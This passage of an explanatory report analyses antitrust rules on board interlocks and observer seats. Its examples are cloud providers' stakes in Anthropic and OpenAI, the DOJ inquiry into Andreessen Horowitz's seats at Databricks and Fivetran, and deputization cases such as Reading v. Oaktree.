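- financial data, including customer usage and revenue;
- confidential work on the joint design of chips.

The partnerships could also allow each company to place engineers at the other. None of this requires a board seat. A cloud provider that knows how much computing capacity a developer will need next year has a fair idea of the developer's plans, and the developer has to share at least some of that information to get the capacity.

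In section 5 of the study, on the partnerships' possible effects, the staff suggested that cloud companies might use what they learned to build competing products. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, voted to publish the study because it gave Congress and the public "valuable insights" from company documents. But he dissented from section 5, again joined by Holyoak, and told readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He thought the study, which took less than a year and covered only five companies, was too limited to support broad conclusions even about the partnerships themselves.

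Ferguson's objection is partly fair, because the staff did not find that a cloud company had misused a partner's secrets. But they described the access itself in section 4, and Ferguson did not dissent from that section. He also did not dismiss the underlying concern, writing that the FTC must ensure that large technology companies "do not control AI innovators" to blunt a competitive threat.

### What the investors hold in late 2026

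The sums in the FTC study are well out of date. By the time Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, including $10 billion at the offering, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Google and six other suppliers, including Microsoft and Nvidia, together bought $26 billion of shares in a private placement. Nvidia committed $10 billion, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

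| Investor in Anthropic | Holding at the offering | Votes from these shares | Main commercial ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | None | Sells it at least $110 billion of services through April 2036; resells Claude |
| Google | 13.4% | None | Sells it at least $121.3 billion of services through July 2033; resells Claude |
| Microsoft | Part of the $26 billion placement | None | Resells Claude |
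| Nvidia | $10 billion of the placement | None | Supplies chips |

The investors' shares in Anthropic are Class N stock, which has no vote except where the law requires one. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders as mainly "strategic business partners". A share generally gains a vote only when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so the investors cannot use these shares to choose the board. An independent trust can appoint four of the seven directors, and the founders control the vote on the other three (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, 2026).

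The contracts also limit how much the two largest investors can own. Amazon would own 23.6% if it converted all its notes, but it cannot do so while a 12% cap on conversions applies, and Lichtenberg reports that Amazon chose not to waive the cap for the offering. Google's agreement allowed for a smaller share purchase, with a note covering the rest, if the full amount would have exceeded an ownership threshold, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

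A company can grant an observer seat by contract, even to an investor whose stock carries no vote. Court filings made public in 2025 showed that Google had no vote, board seat or observer rights at Anthropic, but other investors without a vote may still have observer rights. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists an investors' rights agreement among the exhibits to Anthropic's filing. Start-ups usually grant observer and information rights in such agreements, though these rights commonly end when a company goes public. Rijo also found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted from the public version. Terms like these give a financier a reason to follow a company's sales closely, with or without a seat.

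OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, although it held only 26% of the equity after the October 2025 restructuring. Microsoft's stake of about 27% after the restructuring therefore gives it no right to choose a director, and the same is true of Nvidia, which invested in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round. The commercial board again has a non-voting observer, but Stokel-Walker reports that this is Paul Christiano, a director of the foundation, so the observer represents the foundation rather than an outside investor.

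### Does leaving the boardroom change much?

The CMA's review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is the best evidence of how regulators judge influence. Almost eight months after Microsoft gave up its observer seat, the CMA found that it had a high level of material influence over OpenAI. OpenAI's freedom to buy computing power elsewhere was the change that mattered most to the CMA's conclusion. Ending an exclusive supply contract would probably reduce an investor's influence over a developer more than removing an observer would.

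Anthropic is in a better position than OpenAI was in one respect, because it buys from competing cloud companies and can play them against each other. But it has promised to pay Amazon and Google "regardless of actual usage", which makes it expensive to leave either. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. It is harder to judge whether this dependence amounts to material influence than it was in 2024, when the CMA looked at Google's much smaller investment.

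Anthropic states in its prospectus that the marketplaces also give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", and that its partners may gain insights that help their competing products, Lichtenberg reports. Companies write such risk warnings broadly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are not evidence that Amazon or Google has used the information this way. But the statement about visibility into prices describes how the marketplaces work. Khan, who opened the FTC study, said the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

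An observer still learns things that a supplier does not. A cloud company can see what its own customers pay for Claude, but an observer hears the board discuss products the AI firm may never launch, offers from other investors and what to do if a partner becomes too demanding. Microsoft's observer could have heard OpenAI's directors discuss how to become less dependent on Microsoft. After giving up the seat, Microsoft could learn of such discussions only if somebody at OpenAI chose to pass the information on, though it could still get other information through its commercial dealings with the company.

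## Does the ban cover two partners of one investment firm on rival AI boards?

The ban probably covers two partners if each sits on the board as the firm's representative, but no court appears to have held anyone liable on that basis. The Justice Department has argued for decades that Section 8 covers such pairs, under the theory of deputization. It is now investigating Andreessen Horowitz over seats at two companies that sell data and AI software. Both partners are full directors rather than observers, so the open question is whether two people can count as the one "person" whom the statute forbids to serve on both boards.

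### The investigation of Andreessen Horowitz

Ben Horowitz, who co-founded the firm, is a director of Databricks, and his partner Martin Casado is a director of Fivetran. Fivetran mainly sells connectors and pipelines that copy a business's data from its applications into one place. Databricks sells a platform for storing and analyzing that data. A customer can use both, and the companies compete in some areas but partner in others, according to Axios' *Fed probe of a16z cuts to core of venture capital* (2026).

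Databricks and Fivetran were not rivals when Andreessen Horowitz first invested in them, according to CFi.CN's *司法部调查a16z董事会利益冲突 AI数据赛道引关注* (2026), a Chinese news item. Databricks later launched Lakeflow, whose pipelines and connectors compete directly with Fivetran's main business. Press reports do not give the exact date the overlap began, which matters because of the one-year grace period.

Investors value Databricks at $190 billion, so its total sales may be large enough for the 2% exception to protect the arrangement.

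Almost everything known about the investigation comes from unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported it on August 17, 2026, citing people familiar with the matter who said it was nearly a year old and might end with no action (Stan, 2026, *The DOJ is investigating Andreessen Horowitz over competing board seats*). The Justice Department and Databricks declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Andreessen Horowitz and Fivetran did not respond, according to PYMNTS. Three months later, *The $17 billion DoorDash-Instacart deal puts spotlight on Silicon Valley’s board interlock* (Garfinkle, 2026) still described the department as "reportedly probing" Andreessen Horowitz and mentioned no complaint or settlement.

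The same sources said that the department opened the inquiry at about the time it was reviewing Fivetran's purchase of dbt Labs, another data software company. Casado also had a board seat at dbt Labs. Fivetran announced the deal in October 2025 and completed it in June 2026, after the department cleared it without conditions. That clearance does not settle the board inquiry, which concerns Fivetran and Databricks, because the department reviewed the merger for whether combining Fivetran and dbt Labs would harm competition.

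The inquiry began under the second Trump administration, if the sources' dates are right. Fortune (2026) describes it as continuing the Biden-era campaign against interlocks.

### Can a firm serve as a director?

The Clayton Act defines "person" to include "corporations and associations", so the ban can apply to a firm as well as an individual. Many investment firms are limited liability companies, but this probably does not matter. It is uncertain whether Section 8 applies when the companies sharing a director are LLCs, but the section does not require the person who links them to be a corporation.

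It is harder to argue that a firm can "serve as a director", because state laws can require directors to be human. The investment firm Oaktree raised this point in its defense in 2003, when a cinema operator sued it over board seats at two rival cinema chains. Oaktree's president, Bruce Karsh, sat on the board of Loews, and one of its principals, Stephen Kaplan, sat on the board of Regal.

In *Reading Intern., Inc. v. Oaktree Capital Management LLC* (2003), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected Oaktree's argument, reasoning that someone can serve as a director without being named as one. The judge gave the example of a director, Gepetto, who cannot openly join a competitor's board. He gets his associate Pinocchio elected instead, listens to the meetings through a hidden radio and tells him how to vote. The judge concluded that Gepetto serves on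 that board in any meaningful sense, and a firm can do the same through its employees.

Oaktree also argued that Congress was worried about one person knowing two companies' secrets. The judge thought this argument "verges on the silly", because a director can tell a colleague what happened at a meeting.

The ruling fits the purpose of Section 8 well, but it has good arguments against it. Congressional reports from 1914 complained that one man could not direct fifty corporations as well as fifty men could. That complaint makes sense only if Congress had individuals in mind. The judge answered that the same reports also warned about wealth in the hands of "great corporations", and that passing references to individuals did not show that Congress intended to exempt everyone else.

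A House report from 1990, the year Congress narrowed Section 8, is more awkward for the government. Oaktree cited a footnote in it to argue that the section covers only direct interlocks, in which one individual sits on both boards. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in the Oaktree case, dismissed the footnote as borrowed without explanation from a leading antitrust treatise. By 2003, that treatise supported applying the ban to a bank whose senior officers sat on rival boards.

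The Supreme Court has read Section 8 narrowly before. In 1983 it refused to apply the section to an interlock between a bank and an insurance company, and remarked that the government had not tried to do so for over 60 years. The department has clearly supported deputization only since about 1974, also 60 years after the statute. It has been much more consistent since then, but a court that starts from the text might not give that history much weight.

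Some antitrust lawyers think the agencies are already trying to do too much with Section 8. Nandu Machiraju and two co-authors argue in Competition Policy International's *Antitrust Chronicle* (2023) that the 1990 amendments make it a poor tool for ambitious enforcement.

### Do the partners act for the firm?

Even a court that accepts deputization will not assume that every employee on a board is a deputy. In the Oaktree case, the plaintiffs had to prove that Karsh and Kaplan acted as "puppets or instrumentalities" of the firm rather than in their individual capacities. The Justice Department agreed that this was a question of fact. The judge decided only that the claim could go forward, so the ruling does not establish that Oaktree broke the law.

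Other cases have also stopped short of a finding after trial.

| Case | Who allegedly had people on rival boards | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Cleveland Trust* (1974–75) | A bank | The judge left the question open; a consent decree then adopted deputization |
| *Pocahontas v. Bethlehem Steel* (1987) | A parent company | An appeals court found the allegations too thin and did not decide |
| Machinists' union (1994) | A union, at competing airlines | A consent decree adopted deputization |
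| *Reading v. Oaktree* (2003) | An investment firm, at two cinema chains | The judge accepted deputization and let the claim proceed |
| Tencent and Epic Games (2024) | A technology company | Two directors resigned without admitting liability |

*Square D*, the 1991 decision that the agencies cited in discussing board observers, also accepted deputization. But the people in that case would have served both companies themselves, so Oaktree's lawyers could call it an ordinary interlock.

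Tencent's role at Epic shows the kind of evidence that makes deputization easier to prove. In 2012, Tencent paid $330 million for a large stake in Epic and the right to appoint directors, according to Bloomberg's *Tencent Relinquishes Epic Games Board Seats on Antitrust Concern* (2024). It also owned Riot Games, which competes with Epic. Its two appointees were David Wallerstein, a longtime Tencent executive, and Ben Feder, who ran a separate investment firm.

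Both Tencent directors left Epic's board in December 2024 after the Justice Department objected. The case is a weaker precedent for Andreessen Horowitz than it may appear. The department's *Tencent Removes Two Directors from Epic Games* (2024) refers to the directors' positions on "both the Epic and Tencent boards", which would make those positions ordinary interlocks. Tencent also owned a competitor outright, while Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in both Databricks and Fivetran.

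*Anticompetitive Directors* (Miles, Lemley and Van Loo, 2025), a law review article, argues that venture firms usually control the partners they send to boards. A firm can instruct its partners, judge their performance and dismiss those who disobey. It often has a contractual right to the board seat, and the partners share in its profits. The article argues that this should be enough for the ban to apply in most cases where the firm has invested in at least one of the companies.

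This makes deputization plausible, but having the power to give instructions doesn't prove that anyone used it. Directors also owe legal duties to the company whose board they sit on, and a start-up may want a particular partner for that person's own experience. Investigators would therefore want to see the investment contracts, any reports the partners made to colleagues about board business, and the firm's rules on conflicts of interest.

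Horowitz's seniority complicates the argument because it is odd to describe a co-founder as controlled by his own firm, although a firm has to act through someone, and its leaders are the obvious candidates. The government could instead argue that Horowitz controls Casado, and so serves on Databricks' board himself and on Fivetran's through Casado. It would then have to prove that Horowitz directs what Casado does at Fivetran, which may be difficult because Casado is an experienced partner.

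Andreessen Horowitz could also put an information barrier between the two men, as CFi.CN points out. It isn't publicly known whether the firm has one. An effective barrier would help show that each partner acts independently and would reduce the risk of secrets passing between the companies. But it would not be a complete defense, because both partners would still know that the firm had money in the other company, and either could discourage an aggressive move against it without learning anything confidential. A barrier is also hard to maintain in a small partnership whose members discuss investments together, particularly when one of them founded the firm.

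### How common are these arrangements?

Miles and colleagues looked for cases in which one person sat on the boards of two competitors, and for "investor-level interlocks", in which two people from the same investor sat on the competitors' boards, one on each. They used data from PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment, on 454,334 investors and 75,028 public and private companies with an office in North America.

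| Type of interlock | Interlocks | Companies involved | Share of all companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person on both boards | 1,777 | 2,309 | 3.1% |
| Two people from one investor | 4,632 | 2,927 | 3.9% |

The 2,309 figure is the number of companies, as the article's results show, although its introduction calls them "instances". The investor had put money into both companies in 57% of the investor-level cases and into neither in 22%. The article acknowledges that deputization is harder to argue when the investor has no stake in either company or in their competitors.

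These figures are probably biased downward because PitchBook's board lists are incomplete, averaging only 3.5 people per company. Among companies with at least five known board members, the share with an investor-level interlock rises to 9.9%, and to 15.6% among software companies in that group.

However, the counts do not show how many arrangements are illegal. PitchBook identifies competitors through its own researchers, lists from another data company and search-engine suggestions, such as the names that appear after typing "Uber vs." The authors counted two companies as competitors if either appeared on the other's list. This is more precise than using industry codes, which can put a maker of sinks and a maker of toilets in the same category. But PitchBook's method is proprietary, so the authors could not check its accuracy. A start-up may also regard Google as a rival without selling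 anything that competes with Google.

The authors also did not calculate competitive sales. They compared companies' total revenue with a threshold of about $5 million, so they could not tell whether the exceptions for small overlaps apply. PitchBook had no revenue figure for about a third of the companies with five or more known board members. Its board lists also include advisers and observers, whom a court might not treat as directors.

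The figures also do not show harm. The authors acknowledge that their data cannot establish that investors told anyone to restrain competition, and they found no direct research on the effects of investor-level interlocks. The closest study they cite, by Radhakrishnan Gopalan and two colleagues, found that competitors whose directors sat together on a third company's board charged higher prices, introduced fewer products and were about three times as likely to be convicted of collusion as competitors with no such link. The link may not be the cause, because directors of rival companies may meet more often in industries where collusion is already easy.

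The evidence is better for individuals who sit on two boards. Interest rates on bank loans fell after Italy banned interlocks between banks, according to another study that Miles and colleagues cite. A change in the law makes it easier to separate the effect of interlocks from other differences between companies, but Italian banks are very different from American software start-ups.

Van Loo told Garfinkle that the authors discussed the article's findings with the Justice Department in 2025, and that one of them went through the analysis with officials in July 2026. Fortune's own review found partners from the venture firms Iconiq, Sequoia and Bessemer on the boards of companies that compete or overlap considerably. Two Sequoia partners sat on the boards of DoorDash and Instacart when DoorDash agreed to buy its rival for $17 billion. Lemley worries that shared investors may encourage companies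 to merge, which would end the competition between them.

### What would enforcement cost start-ups?

Venture investors tend to specialize, so the partner who best understands a start-up's market may work for a firm that has invested in the start-up's competitors. Axios quotes a maxim attributed to the investor John Doerr: "No conflict, no interest." Miles and colleagues discuss research in which start-ups with venture capitalists on their boards were more likely to go public and less likely to fail, and directors with several board seats were associated with faster growth.

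Those results do not prove that the directors caused the success, because venture firms choose companies they expect to do well. Some of the benefit could also come from weaker competition. Still, start-ups seek out experienced directors, and CFi.CN suggests that a forced resignation at Andreessen Horowitz could make board support from leading venture firms less attractive.

A resignation would be less disruptive than it may sound, because Andreessen Horowitz could keep its shares in both companies and the start-up could appoint an independent director in the partner's place. The start-up would lose a director who knows its business, but it could discuss how to compete with a rival without that rival's investor in the room. This trade-off seems reasonable once the overlap between the companies is large and lasting. It is harder to justify when the competing product is new and may fail, which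 is partly why the statute has a grace period and exempts small sales.

Miles and colleagues propose that companies notify the government before appointing a director who might create an interlock. Officials could then approve some appointments, for example where expertise is scarce. But notification at appointment would not have caught a pair like Databricks and Fivetran, which became competitors only later. Investors would also need to check regularly for new overlaps, perhaps whenever a portfolio company launches a major product.

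Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, faced a similar change as an individual. He was also a director of Figma, which makes software for designing apps and websites and had worked closely with Anthropic. He resigned from Figma's board on April 14, 2026. Figma disclosed his departure the same day The Information reported that Anthropic was adding design tools that could compete with Figma's main product, according to *Anthropic CPO leaves Figma's board*. Anthropic launched Claude Design three days later (Esther, 2026, *Mike Krieger Exits Figma Board as Anthropic Targets the Canvas*).

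Figma said in its filing that Krieger had not left because of a disagreement, and it did not mention antitrust law. The timing suggests that he left because of Anthropic's new design tool, but Section 8 probably did not require him to leave so soon. Anthropic could have had few or no sales from a tool it had not yet launched, and Krieger might have had a year's grace after the companies became competitors. If he had stayed beyond that, the government would not have needed to rely on deputization, because he would have held both positions himself. It would still have had to show that Anthropic's board had elected or chosen him as an officer.
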